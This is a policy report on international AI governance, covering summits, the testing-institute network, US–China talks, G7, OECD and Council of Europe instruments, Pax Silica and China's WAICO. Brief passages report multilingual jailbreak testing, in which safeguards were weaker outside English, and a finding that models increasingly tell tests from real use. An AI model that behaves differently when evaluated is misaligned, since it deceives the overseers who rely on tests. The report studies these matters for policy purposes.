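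| New Delhi, February 2026 | About 90 countries and organisations, including the United States, China and the United Kingdom | None of the leading AI powers |

At Bletchley, a smaller group of governments, without China, agreed with leading developers that governments should be able to test new models before release. Five months later, Politico reported that most of the leading developers had not given the British institute a model before launching it. Access improved from late 2024, and 30 assessments in two years is a substantial number. However, it is unclear from the total how many took place before release or how much the testers could see.

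At the Seoul summit, 16 developers, including China's Zhipu and the Emirati company G42, agreed to publish safety frameworks before the next summit. Each framework was to describe the risks the company would consider intolerable and what it would do if a model came close to them. The companies also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep those risks below their limits. Several more companies joined later, and the International AI Safety Report counts 12 that published or updated such frameworks in 2025, so most signatories did produce one. But each company sets its own limits and can rewrite them, and outsiders can't easily tell whether it would shelve a valuable model.

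Governments did worse on their own part of the agreement. The ministers in Seoul wanted to work out shared thresholds for severe risk, which would define when a model's abilities called for action, regardless of which company built it. They wanted proposals ready for Paris, but the Paris statement contains no such thresholds.

France renamed the event the AI Action Summit and widened it to cover jobs, culture, energy and public-interest AI. The American vice-president, JD Vance, told the meeting that he had come to talk about AI's opportunities, not its safety. The United States did not sign the summit's declaration. Britain didn't either, but for nearly the opposite reason. Its government found the text too vague on global governance and too light on national security. Two months later, the International Energy Agency opened an observatory of AI's energy use, fulfilling one of the promises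 governments had made in Paris. This promise was comparatively easy to keep because the agency already collected energy statistics and no developer had to hand over a model.

The AI Impact Summit in New Delhi was the first of the summits held in a developing country, and it completed their shift in focus towards development. Its declaration is mostly about spreading AI's benefits: access to basic resources, skills, science and uses in public services. Developers promised to publish anonymised data on how people use their products and to strengthen tests in more languages and cultural settings. Microsoft has since released national usage estimates for the first two quarters of 2026, but its series began before the summit, so the promise may have changed little. The language tests would matter more to most of the countries present, but it is too early to say that developers have kept that promise.

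This sequence was partly a decline, in which each text gained signatures by asking for less. Governments that signed at New Delhi accepted no duty to test anything, which helps to explain why the United States could sign there after refusing in Paris. But the consensus at Bletchley was among only 28 invited countries, and most of the world had no part in deciding that catastrophic risk should come first. A government whose schools lack electricity has good reason to treat access as an important subject for a summit. Still, something was lost, because no summit since Seoul has returned to the thresholds that ministers asked for there. Switzerland is to host the next summit in Geneva in 2027.

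### The network of testing institutes

Testing institutes took over some of the technical work that the summits dropped. Ten of these institutes, or government offices that did the same job, formed an international network in San Francisco in November 2024. The members came from Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. In December 2025 the members renamed it from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator. The British and American institutes had already removed the word "safety" from their own names that year.

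To join the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, a country needs a body that can do the work and, in practice, the agreement of existing members. There is no treaty to ratify. Nearly all the founders had signed a statement on safety science at Seoul, and Kenya joined as the only African member. China, which has its own association of AI safety research bodies, was not among the founders.

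The US Secretary of State, Antony Blinken, chaired a UN Security Council debate on AI in December 2024. According to dig.watch's *9821st meeting* (2024), the United States cited the new network as part of its search for a global consensus. China and Russia, which are outside the network, were critical. China opposed the imposition of rules by a small number of countries and wanted equal access for developing nations, while Russia accused Western countries of trying to dominate AI governance. These criticisms only partly apply to the network, because it doesn't write rules. However, its methods could become the standard way to test a model, and countries outside it would then be using tests they hadn't helped design.

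The members have published three joint exercises. In the first, a pilot for the San Francisco meeting, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on academic knowledge, on several languages and on whether it invented facts missing from a text it had been given. They found that small differences in how each institute set up a test could change the score. Two governments may therefore disagree about a model's safety only because they ran it with different settings.

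Singapore led the second exercise, the most informative one for countries where English is not the main language. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*, the published account, lists nine of the ten members as participants, all but the United States. They tested two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2, in Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu. The prompts covered violent crime, non-violent crime, privacy, intellectual property and "jailbreaks" (attempts to trick a model into ignoring its safeguards).

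The teams translated more than 6,000 prompts and collected the models' answers. Another AI model and people who knew the language then judged whether the answers were acceptable. Safeguards tended to be somewhat weaker outside English, and weakest against jailbreaks. How much the AI and human judges disagreed varied by language and kind of harm. Most large-scale testing relies on AI judges because human review is slow and expensive. If the AI judge misreads Telugu, a model can pass a Telugu safety test it should have failed, and nobody will notice the error until a Telugu speaker reads the answers.

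Differences between languages should be interpreted cautiously. If the testers spread the prompts evenly, each language had roughly 600, or about 120 for each kind of harm. For a model that answers acceptably nine times out of ten, chance could move a language's score on one kind of harm by about five points either way. Evidence of a weakness across many languages is therefore more reliable than a ranking of, say, Malay above Farsi on privacy. A literal translation also does not always test the same thing as the original, because a reference to an American bank or drug may mean little to a reader in Nairobi. The institutes concluded that future tests need prompts adapted to local culture and clearer instructions for the human judges.

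The third exercise, in 2025, dealt with agents, meaning AI systems that take actions as well as answer questions. Singapore led the work on leaks of sensitive information and on fraud, and Britain led the work on hacking. This time the institutes used both open-weight and closed models, but their main aim was to improve testing methods, and they did not try to rank the models. An agent can fail a hacking task because it lacks the skill, runs out of time or is stopped by a fault in the test software. The final score looks the same in all three cases, so testers have to read the record of the agent's steps to find the cause.

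Open-weight models suit joint exercises like these because every institute can run the same model without asking permission, and outsiders can repeat the tests. However, Gemma 2 and Mistral Large were not the most capable models of their day. Results on an unreleased closed model stay with the institutes that have an agreement with its developer. Kenya's membership got Kiswahili included in the multilingual tests, which is a real benefit, but the network does not oblige Britain or the United States to show Kenya what they find in a frontier model before its release.

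### The International AI Safety Report

Governments outside the network can still read the International AI Safety Report, the most lasting product of the Bletchley summit. The British government asked Yoshua Bengio to chair it. An interim version came out in time for the Seoul summit, and full editions followed in January 2025 and February 2026. Its writers, like the members of the UN Panel that Bengio now also co-chairs, review published research and don't run their own tests.

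More than 100 experts contributed to the 2026 edition. The chair and a core group recruit the writers for their knowledge of a subject, and most are academics. About 30 countries, the EU, the OECD and the UN each nominate a member to an advisory panel, which comments on drafts, but the writers decide the content. The panel's list of countries grew out of the invitations to Bletchley and now includes China, India, Brazil, Nigeria, Kenya and Rwanda. The United States had a nominee in 2025 but is not on the 2026 list. The countries on the panel make up less than a sixth of the UN's membership, so most governments receive the finished report without having had a chance to comment on a draft.

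The International AI Safety Report gives governments practical information. The 2026 edition reports that several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help a novice make a biological weapon. It also finds that models have become better at telling a test from real use. An official who buys AI for hospitals can use that second finding to ask the supplier who monitors the system after installation and what happens if it does something it never did in testing. Without the report, the ministry might have needed a specialist on its staff to know to ask these questions.

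The International AI Safety Report describes general patterns across many systems, so a health ministry can't use it to find out whether a particular model is safe for its own patients in their own language. The full report also appears only once a year, while developers release new frontier models every few months. Two shorter updates in late 2025 were meant to narrow this gap, but a government that must decide this month about a model released last month will still have little to rely on except the developer's word.

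### The US–China dialogue and incident channel

Neither the network nor the report gives the United States and China, the two leading AI powers, a way to warn each other quickly. American and Chinese officials held AI talks in Geneva in May 2024, and that November Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The talks then lapsed. In Beijing in May 2026, President Trump and Xi agreed to launch an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S*. The Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) described the coming talks as the first of their kind under the Trump administration.

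The negotiators have changed since 2024. Diplomats and technology officials shaped the earlier round, but Fudan CGAIG, a research centre at Fudan University in Shanghai, expected the two countries' trade teams to coordinate the new one. It saw this as an advantage because trade officials meet often and already have working contacts. It also expected the talks to lean towards export controls and the governance of models. That could give the dialogue more substance, but it could also lead negotiators to use warnings about dangerous models as bargaining chips.

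U.S. and Chinese officials had met by 24 September (Roytburg, 2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*). Trump was much less enthusiastic in public that day, although his officials had already announced plans for an incident line. He wrote that AI would be a big topic with Xi, "but I want to leave it exactly where it is", and that China took the same view (Political Wire, 2026, *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails*). The two presidents ended their summit without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026, *Before the first AI crisis*).

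The United States and China both announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. The White House published a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), late on 25 September, and China published its own list the next day. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two versions, which nearly match. The American text puts the next exchange "by November 2026", while the Chinese text says "in November 2026".

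A stranger difference between the American and Chinese accounts is what they call AI. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House announced that both sides had agreed to call AI "super intelligence", or SI, Trump's preferred term. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) includes no such agreement among its eight points and calls the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The difference probably has no practical effect. But "super intelligence" normally suggests systems far beyond human ability, so officials who are to report "SI incidents" to each other will need to know that the term also covers ordinary chatbots.

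Both texts share a bigger gap. As Berkowitz points out, it isn't clear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel, or what each side would have to tell the other. The Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow, to which people have compared the channel, connected two governments that knew what a missile launch was. By contrast, an AI agent built on an American developer's model could break into a Chinese power company from rented machines in a third country without Washington knowing. If Washington did know, it would have to decide whether this was an AI incident, a crime or an intelligence matter, and whether a warning would expose a weakness that China could use. A channel helps with such decisions only if officials have settled some of them in advance.

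China presents the dialogue as an addition to the UN process. Foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said on 28 September that China valued the UN's central role in AI governance and was also ready to keep talking to the United States, Xinhua's Japanese service reported. Trump had told the General Assembly six days earlier that he rejected any global scheme to control AI. Talks between the two governments suit both positions, because China loses nothing at the UN by holding them and the United States does not have to accept rules set by others.

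### What Shenzhen added

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November in Shenzhen, during a summit of Pacific economies. The two governments' accounts of this meeting differ more than their accounts of the September meeting. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi calls for closer communication and coordination to guard against AI's safety risks and to keep AI under human control. The article attributes no view on AI to Trump and doesn't mention military AI. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reported Trump's warning that regulation could hold back innovation.

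The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, gave the news about weapons a day later in a television interview. He said the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). In the same interview he gave a narrower version, that no "major military operation" should start without a human being involved. The narrower version might allow a drone to choose a target alone once a commander had ordered the attack, which the first version would rule out.

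Udinmwen (2026) observes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the understanding would work. The 2024 agreement on nuclear weapons was narrower, but both governments put it in their written accounts, so each could hold the other to it. One American official has described the 2026 understanding, but China's account contains only a general phrase about human control, which is at most compatible with that description. It seems fair to treat the understanding as a statement of intent that China has not yet confirmed.

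Bessent insisted that competition between the two countries would not affect the understanding. In the same interview, AsiaOne reported, he argued that American developers had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers were already using. The US Commerce Department had tightened China's access to advanced chips, including chips in data centres abroad, three days before the presidents met. A Chinese official deciding whether to report a failure in a Chinese model would have reason to worry that the US might use the report to justify further restrictions. American officials would have a similar worry about revealing a weakness in an American model.

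Neither Bessent's interview, as reported, nor Xinhua's account of the meeting mentions the incident channel or the exchange that both governments had promised for November. The presidents expect to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami. If the two governments start using the channel, other countries will have no right to know what they share through it, even about an incident that began on machines in those countries' own territory.

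## Agreements among allied and like-minded states

States that broadly trust one another have also made their own arrangements on AI. The G7 has a voluntary code for companies, the OECD has principles and a research partnership, and the Council of Europe has a treaty on AI and human rights. The newest is Pax Silica, a coalition that the United States launched in December 2025 to secure the supply chains behind AI. Most African states take part in none of the four, while Britain and Japan take part in all of them. Small groups like these may agree faster, and the usual argument for them is that they can admit others later.

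### The G7 code and the company reports

Japan started the Hiroshima AI Process during its G7 presidency in 2023, and by October the members had agreed on a voluntary code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI. Its eleven points include testing for risks before and after release, publishing what a system can and can't do, guarding model weights against theft and helping users recognise AI-generated content.

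The G7 could not tell from the code alone who was following it. In 2024 its members asked the OECD to find a way to do so, according to the UK government's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima Artificial Intelligence Process* (2024). The OECD tested a reporting form with 20 organisations in 10 countries and opened the scheme in February 2025. Companies describe in their own words how they assess risks, report incidents and share information, and the OECD publishes their full answers under their names. CADE's *OECD introduces reporting system for G7 Hiroshima AI code of conduct implementation* states that being listed by the OECD is not an endorsement or a certificate. The published answers may therefore differ from what companies actually do.

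Thirteen companies committed to the first round of reporting, according to Digital Policy Alert's *OECD launched framework to monitor application of the G7 Hiroshima AI Code* (2025). Six were American, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and seven were Japanese. The OECD's *A milestone in international AI transparency* counts 19 organisations in the first batch of reports. UDLAP, a Mexican university, put the total at 24 by late 2025, a small number for a code addressed to every developer of advanced AI. The total may have grown since mid-2026, when the OECD (2026) released a simpler form to help small and medium-sized firms take part.

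Everything the companies file is free to read, so a hospital buyer in Ghana sees the same report from Google as a buyer in Germany. But UDLAP warns that the reports are sometimes hard to compare because companies can answer in any style. This will most affect buyers without technical staff. Governments outside the G7 can join a Friends Group that Japan set up in May 2024, which began with about 50 countries and regions. Its members support the code and discuss how to apply it, but the G7 invited them only after it had finished writing the code.

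### The G7 at Evian

Three days before the G7 summit at Evian, France, on 15–17 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend two frontier models on national security grounds. Users in allied countries lost access without notice, which became an urgent problem for the G7 leaders. *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7* (Bitter, 2026) reports that founders and chief executives of AI companies joined a working session with G7 leaders for the first time at the summit. They came from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, from a leading AI company in each of the other G7 countries, and from one in India.

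G7 leaders agreed to the "sharing of data, impartial evaluations and common standards" for assessing AI models. They also wanted the G7's cyber expert group to improve the exchange of information about frontier models. Finance officials, regulators and cybersecurity experts are to study how these models could affect financial stability, productivity and jobs, according to techpartner.news' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* (2026). The article also reported talks on a "trusted partners" scheme for access to American models.

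The other members probably gained most from the direct contact at Evian. European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen could make the case to the American companies over lunch that EU use of the best models was in both sides' interest. Most governments had no such chance. Still, nothing the leaders agreed there obliges the United States to keep a model available. Bitter describes the other members as pursuing cooperation with the United States and independence from it at the same time, with hundreds of billions of dollars going towards independence.

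### The OECD and the Global Partnership on AI

The OECD adopted its AI Principles in May 2019. They consist of five principles for AI systems, such as transparency and accountability, and five recommendations to governments, such as investing in research and skills. They aren't binding, and non-members such as Brazil, Egypt and Peru have also adopted them. A month later, the G20 endorsed principles drawn from the OECD's text, so China, Russia, Indonesia and South Africa accepted much of the same wording.

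The Global Partnership on AI (GPAI), proposed by Canada and France, began in June 2020 as a separate body and merged with the OECD's AI work in July 2024. At the merger it had 44 member countries, six of them outside the OECD: Argentina, Brazil, India, Senegal, Serbia and Singapore. These six take part on an equal footing with OECD members, so India, for example, has a say in the OECD's AI work that it doesn't have in its other business. Another country can join if it commits to the OECD's AI principles and the existing members accept it.

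Members steer the programme of work, and much of its output is public. The OECD plans to publish live data on countries' AI compute and is developing an AI Policy Toolkit with regions and countries beyond GPAI's membership. A ministry with three people working on AI could use such a toolkit to draft a national strategy without hiring consultants.

### The Council of Europe's convention

The Council of Europe (2024), a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, wrote a treaty, the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence. It would oblige each party to keep AI used by public authorities, or by companies acting for them, consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. If a welfare office used an AI system to decide who receives a disability benefit, for example, the government would have to make sure that the office documents the system, that anyone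 it turns down gets enough information to contest the decision, and that they can complain to an authority. Governments would also have to assess risks repeatedly, require testing before first use where appropriate, and consider banning uses incompatible with human rights.

The convention has wide exemptions. It does not cover national defence, and a party need not apply it to activities that protect its national security. It also exempts research and development on systems not yet in use, unless testing them could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A company could therefore train a frontier model and study it for months before the convention applied.

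For companies acting on their own account, each party chooses between applying the convention's principles directly and taking "other appropriate measures". Norway has chosen the first and Ukraine the second, while the EU will rely on its AI Act, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. Each party must set up independent oversight at home and report to a conference of the parties within two years. Enforcement is still light, because the convention has no court and parties settle disputes by negotiation.

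The Dutch register lists 21 signatories: 15 of the Council's members, Canada, Israel, Japan, the United States, Uruguay, and the EU. Only the EU has ratified, on 15 May 2026. The convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, including at least three from the Council's member states, so the EU's does not count towards those three. No EU country has signed separately, so the three will probably have to come from signatories such as Norway, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. Even if four more ratifications arrived in mid-December 2026, the waiting period would delay entry into force until 1 April 2027. Until the convention enters into force, it binds nobody, including the EU. The United States signed under the Biden administration and seems unlikely to ratify while it rejects international rules on AI.

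How a non-European state can join the convention depends on whether it took part in the drafting. The Council of Europe lists eleven non-member states that did: Argentina, Australia, Canada, Costa Rica, the Holy See, Israel, Japan, Mexico, Peru, the United States and Uruguay. They can sign now and ratify when they are ready. Any other non-European state, such as Kenya or Indonesia, has to wait until the convention is in force. The Council's Committee of Ministers may then invite it to accede, but only if every existing party consents.

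When the convention opened for signature, the Council of Europe (2024) announced that countries from all over the world would be eligible to join. That is true in law, but none of the eleven non-member states that could sign is in Africa, so no African government could have joined Canada and Japan when they signed in February 2025. The Council of Europe reported that the two countries signed just before a side event on African engagement in AI governance.

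Parties to the convention will exchange information about AI's effects on human rights, including risks found in research. They are only "encouraged" to involve other states in these exchanges or to help them meet the convention's standards. An excluded state loses less here than it might elsewhere, because any parliament can copy the convention's duties into national law without an invitation. The convention provides no models, chips or money to anyone.

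### Pax Silica and the San Francisco Declaration

Pax Silica covers the critical minerals, energy, chip factories and data centres that AI depends on, and the ports and cables that connect them. One of its aims is to make allies less dependent on China, as Jewish Insider's *State Department champions economic initiative uniting allies toward AI, tech collaboration* (2026) explains. China refines most of the world's rare earths, for example, and a country that buys them only from China has few alternatives if Beijing stops selling.

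The United States, Australia, Britain, Israel, Japan, Singapore and South Korea signed Pax Silica's founding declaration in December 2025. It had 25 signatories by August 2026, according to *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (2026), a timeline by the American technology think tank ITIF. The newcomers include Chile, Kazakhstan, Paraguay and the Philippines. Another 2026 text, the AI Opportunity Statement, had 35 signatories. It appears to be the declaration that MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) describes, whose signatories commit to growth over strict regulation of AI. The United States is thus asking its partners to support its position on regulation as well as to trade with one another.

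On 15 November 2026, the seven founders and the next three countries to join (India, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates) signed a more detailed text, the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity. *US, Allies Sign AI Pact In SF* (Maxwell, 2026) reported that Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden were expected to follow.

The ten agreed on what to protect. The first category is sensitive technology, from software and materials to manufacturing know-how, that could give a hostile actor a military, intelligence or economic advantage. The second is critical infrastructure, such as ports, power networks and the digital platforms that manage them. Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026) lists the subjects of five proposed working groups, in which "SI" is again the Trump administration's term for AI:

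- policies that favour innovation
- the adoption of SI in important parts of the economy
- cooperation along the whole supply chain for SI technology
- safe harbours and hubs for supply-chain security
- the security and resilience of SI

The declaration is a political commitment. As Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026) points out, it creates no treaty duties, tariffs or trade bans, and the governments would have to decide on any such measures later. It could still have practical effects, because the signatories also called for stricter enforcement of their national rules on sensitive technology, which in several of these countries include export controls on chips.

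The benefits to members are less certain. In March 2026 the US State Department said it intended to put $250 million into a Pax Silica Fund for minerals, manufacturing and chip supply chains. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) could not establish from public records how much of this Congress had approved or the department had spent. The department also offered up to $50 million for a cargo-checking system that would start in Panama, although the public grant listing gave the programme's total funding as $0. The system would compare manifests, customs declarations and shipping records to select risky cargo for inspection and speed up approved shipments. Exporters that failed to qualify as trusted shippers could lose business to those that did. By mid-November, Bureaucracy Times had been unable to confirm that anyone had won the grant.

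The Philippines, which joined Pax Silica in April, has agreed to host a large industrial hub at New Clark City, north of Manila, on a site the size of about 3,000 football fields. Maxwell reports government estimates that the hub could use up to 90 million litres of water a day, roughly the household use of 600,000 people at 150 litres each. More than 70 organisations have formed a network against the project, fearing it would strain water and electricity supplies and displace hundreds of Indigenous Ayta people. In May the head of the Philippine agency responsible for the site said that the United States had asked for American law to apply there and that the Philippines had refused. Jacob Helberg, the US official who leads Pax Silica, replied that the United States only wanted legal certainty for investors. The hub could bring the Philippines factories and skills, but people living nearby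 would bear much of the burden even if most of the computing served customers abroad.

### China's objection and the members' reply

China's Foreign Ministry responded to the San Francisco Declaration by repeating that AI is a common asset of humanity and that nobody should form exclusive blocs around it. The state science newspaper, Science and Technology Daily, developed the argument in *A Political Pact Cannot Put Brakes on Global AI Cooperation* (2026). Its reporters argue that AI depends on researchers, factories and customers in many countries, so cutting China out would raise costs, slow development and deprive other countries' companies of a large market. They also cite a January analysis by Spain's Elcano Royal Institute, which found that Pax Silica had principles but no mechanism to carry them out. A day later, the newspaper's *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI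 Cooperation* (2026) called the signatories an "exclusive small circle".

The point about cost is sound, since a buyer that gives up its cheapest supplier usually pays more. But the newspaper's arguments conflict, because a pact too weak to carry out its principles can't do much damage to global supply chains. If the five working groups meet, they would also answer part of Elcano's criticism.

The signatories defend the pact on security grounds, and its text does not name China. According to the State Department, as reported by the Times of Oman, economic security is fundamental to national security, and no country can secure the foundations of AI alone. A stolen chip design could help a hostile army, and whoever controls a port's computers could stop its shipments. China strengthened this argument in 2025 by restricting exports of rare earths. The danger of relying on a single supplier is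 real and justifies buying from more countries and guarding sensitive technology. But it gives members little reason to help countries that have neither minerals nor chip factories, and those countries have the most to gain from equal access.

The term "exclusive" is also only partly accurate, because Kazakhstan and Singapore belong both to Pax Silica and to WAICO, the rival organisation that China founded in Shanghai. Neither side has so far made countries choose between the two, at least over membership.

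### Do small groups agree faster and open up later?

| Arrangement | From start of work to first text | Participants at first | Latest count |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD AI Principles | About a year | 42 countries | 46 countries and the EU (2024) |
| G7 Hiroshima code | About 5 months | 7 countries and the EU | Unchanged, apart from the Friends Group |
| Council of Europe convention | 5 years | 57 states and the EU took part in drafting | 21 signatories, 1 ratification |
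| Pax Silica | Signed on the day of its launch | 7 countries | 25 signatories (August 2026) |

Small groups have been faster when the text was voluntary. The G7 wrote its code in about five months, while the UN needed eleven months after the Global Digital Compact just to settle how its Panel and Dialogue would work. The Council of Europe's record suggests that making a text legally binding slows governments more than involving more states does. Its negotiations took five years, and the treaty is still not in force more than two years after the signing ceremony. However, 57 states took part, so this is weaker evidence of how quickly a small group could conclude a treaty.

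Three of the four have also gained participants. The exception is the G7, where Canada, in 1976, was the last country to join and stay. Russia joined in the 1990s but was out by 2014. Elsewhere, participation by governments has grown most where signing commits them to the least. The number of governments endorsing Pax Silica's general principles more than tripled in eight months, and it then began detailed cooperation with ten of them. Similarly, far more states negotiated the Council of Europe's AI convention than have signed it, and far more have signed it than have ratified it.

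These agreements have spread written standards and information much further than money or technology. The convention's definition of an AI system closely follows the OECD's, the G20 took up the OECD's principles, and anyone can read the company reports filed under the Hiroshima code. Even members have few guarantees of receiving money or technology. Asia Society's *ASEAN hedges with Pax Silica* suggests that South-East Asian countries could bargain as a bloc for technology transfer, factories that process their minerals at home, and advance notice before Washington restricts access to frontier models. Britain and Japan, which belong to the G7 and helped to found Pax Silica, received no such notice in June 2026.

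## The World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai

With the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), China is setting up an intergovernmental body in Shanghai that any state may apply to join and in which every member will have a vote. The G7, by contrast, wrote its code of conduct first and then invited other countries to support it. Representatives of 29 states signed WAICO's founding agreement on 16 July 2026, and by November China counted 38 founding members. The agreement must be ratified before it can enter into force, and the first ratification, China's, came only that month.

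### From the 2023 initiative to the signing

Xi Jinping presented China's Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023, two weeks before the Bletchley summit. Among other things, this statement of principles called for a greater voice for developing countries, opposed exclusive groups, and supported talks within the UN on an international institution to govern AI. SESEC is a project that follows Chinese standard-setting for European standards bodies. Its *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* traces WAICO to two of the initiative's ideas: that countries should respect each other's sovereignty when they deploy AI, and that AI should be a global public good, developed under the UN framework. WAICO is independent of the UN, so it departs from part of the second idea.

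China Daily's *China proposes global cooperation body on AI* (2025) reported that Premier Li Qiang proposed the organisation on 26 July 2025 at the World AI Conference, a yearly event in Shanghai. China issued a Global AI Governance Action Plan at the same conference. According to Digital Watch's *China issues action plan for global AI governance*, the plan called for consensus on technical standards, cooperation on safety, and support for countries developing AI "suited to their national conditions". Although China was starting its own organisation, the plan also backed the UN's Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue, whose terms governments were still negotiating in New York.

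Chinese foreign ministry official Ma Zhaoxu said in 2025 that the new organisation would first draft technical and ethical guidelines (Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China*). Xi took the proposal to a summit of Pacific economies in South Korea that November. Officials in Beijing were stepping up preparations by June 2026, according to Fudan University's *China Steps Up Preparations for World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026).

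The signing came less than a year after Li's speech, whereas the Council of Europe spent five years on its AI convention. The Shanghai agreement was quicker partly because a single government led the work. It also sets up an organisation and leaves the rules for AI to later, so governments had much less to argue about.

### Who has signed, and whether the agreement is in force

The signatories sent officials with quite different ranks and portfolios. Kazakhstan sent its minister for AI, Indonesia its coordinating minister for economic affairs and Russia a deputy chief of staff from the president's office, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). Guterres attended the ceremony. The conference that opened the next day drew official representatives from 102 countries and international organisations, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's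 *WAIC 2026 seals major deals, deepens global ties* (2026). Many governments therefore came to Shanghai without signing the agreement.

Eight more states signed two weeks later, Dominica on 30 July and the other seven on 31 July, some through ministers and some through their embassies in Beijing. Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) describes the main ceremony on 31 July. SESEC lists the 37 states by region, counting Russia as Asian.

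| Region | Signed on 16 July 2026 | Signed on 30–31 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Asia (16) | Cambodia, China, Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Laos, Malaysia, Myanmar, Oman, Pakistan, Russia, Tajikistan, Uzbekistan | Brunei, Iran, Vietnam |
| Africa (13) | Algeria, Cameroon, Ethiopia, Kenya, Lesotho, Mozambique, Republic of the Congo, Senegal, South Africa, Zambia | Sudan, Tanzania, Togo |
| Latin America and Caribbean (5) | Brazil, Cuba, Nicaragua, Venezuela | Dominica |
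| Europe (3) | Belarus, Serbia | Georgia |

SESEC cites a Chinese estimate that these 37 states hold nearly half of the world's population and territory. The estimate is generous on population, since recent figures for the 37 add up to about 3.3 billion people, or 40% of the world's population. China accounts for more than two-fifths of that total.

The agreement takes effect once three states have ratified it. The standing committee of China's legislature approved it on 6 November, Xinhua reported. Three days later the foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that China was the first to ratify, that the organisation was still in preparation and that more countries were welcome (Xinhua). The 38 "founding members" he counted are signatories, most of which still have to take the treaty through their own legal procedures. Until two more states ratify it, WAICO's Council cannot meet and the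 organisation cannot collect a budget.

With such a low threshold, WAICO could start work with three members and stay small for years, according to Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law at the University of the Aegean who has analysed the agreement article by article. He thinks that if the others were slow to follow, its future would be in doubt and some members might consider leaving.

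### The Council, the Secretariat and the money

WAICO's two organs will be a Council of member states, which makes decisions, and a Secretariat, which carries them out. The Council elects a chairperson "with due regard to equitable geographical distribution" and can set up working groups and other subsidiary bodies. When SESEC wrote about WAICO after the July signings, China had not yet announced who would lead it.

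Decisions need a quorum of two-thirds of all members, or 26 of 38. The Council first tries to reach consensus, so any single government can hold out for changes. If all efforts at consensus fail, two-thirds of the members present and voting can decide. If only 26 members attended and all voted, 18 could carry a decision, which is fewer than half the membership.

Magliveras makes two calculations of this kind, and both need correcting. He finds that 13 votes would be enough in a Council of 29, but the quorum would be 20, and a two-thirds majority of 20 is 14. He also warns that in a Council of three, where two members make a quorum, one could decide alone. One vote out of two is only half, so this could happen only if the other member abstained and the Council did not count abstentions as votes. His broader concern still holds, because two governments could run the World AI Cooperation Organization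 if its Council had only three members.

China and Dominica, a Caribbean island with about 70,000 people, would each have one vote. If all 38 states joined and voted, any 13 could block a proposal, including one made by China. On paper, this arrangement is more equal than the G7's.

WAICO will get its money from several sources, including yearly contributions from its members. The scale for these contributions is based on the classes used by the Universal Postal Union, the UN agency for postal services, which has ten classes and an extra one for the least developed countries. WAICO's Council may also consider a country's level of development and ability to pay. The Council has not yet set the amounts.

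WAICO may also accept money from other governments, international organisations, companies and individuals, and it may earn revenue from its projects. Under Article 9, the Council must approve outside contributions, and they must not distort the organisation's purposes. The article does not require contributions to be published, although the UN requires this for gifts to its Scientific Panel. WAICO intends to bring buyers of AI together with sellers, and a ministry using that service would want to know if a company that sells AI systems had helped to pay for it.

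Any state may apply to join WAICO without having to meet criteria on human rights, technology or anything else. This makes it close to a universal forum, but the Council approves each application, so existing members could in principle turn a country away. A member leaving WAICO must give at least a year's written notice and pay what it owes. The Council may also admit non-member states and intergovernmental organisations as observers, which could suit a government that wants to follow the work without endorsing it. Observers' rights to speak, see documents or join working groups will probably depend on rules of procedure that the Council has yet to adopt.

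### What members would have to share

A country that ratifies the agreement takes on very little. The one continuing obligation that Magliveras singles out is the annual contribution. He identifies no duty to share a model, lend computing time or disclose test results. The agreement gives WAICO itself six functions:

- matching supply with demand among its members
- cooperation on capacity-building
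- aligning AI strategies, governance rules and technical standards
- scientific cooperation and an open-source ecosystem
- promoting global AI governance, in line with the UN process
- cooperation with other international organisations

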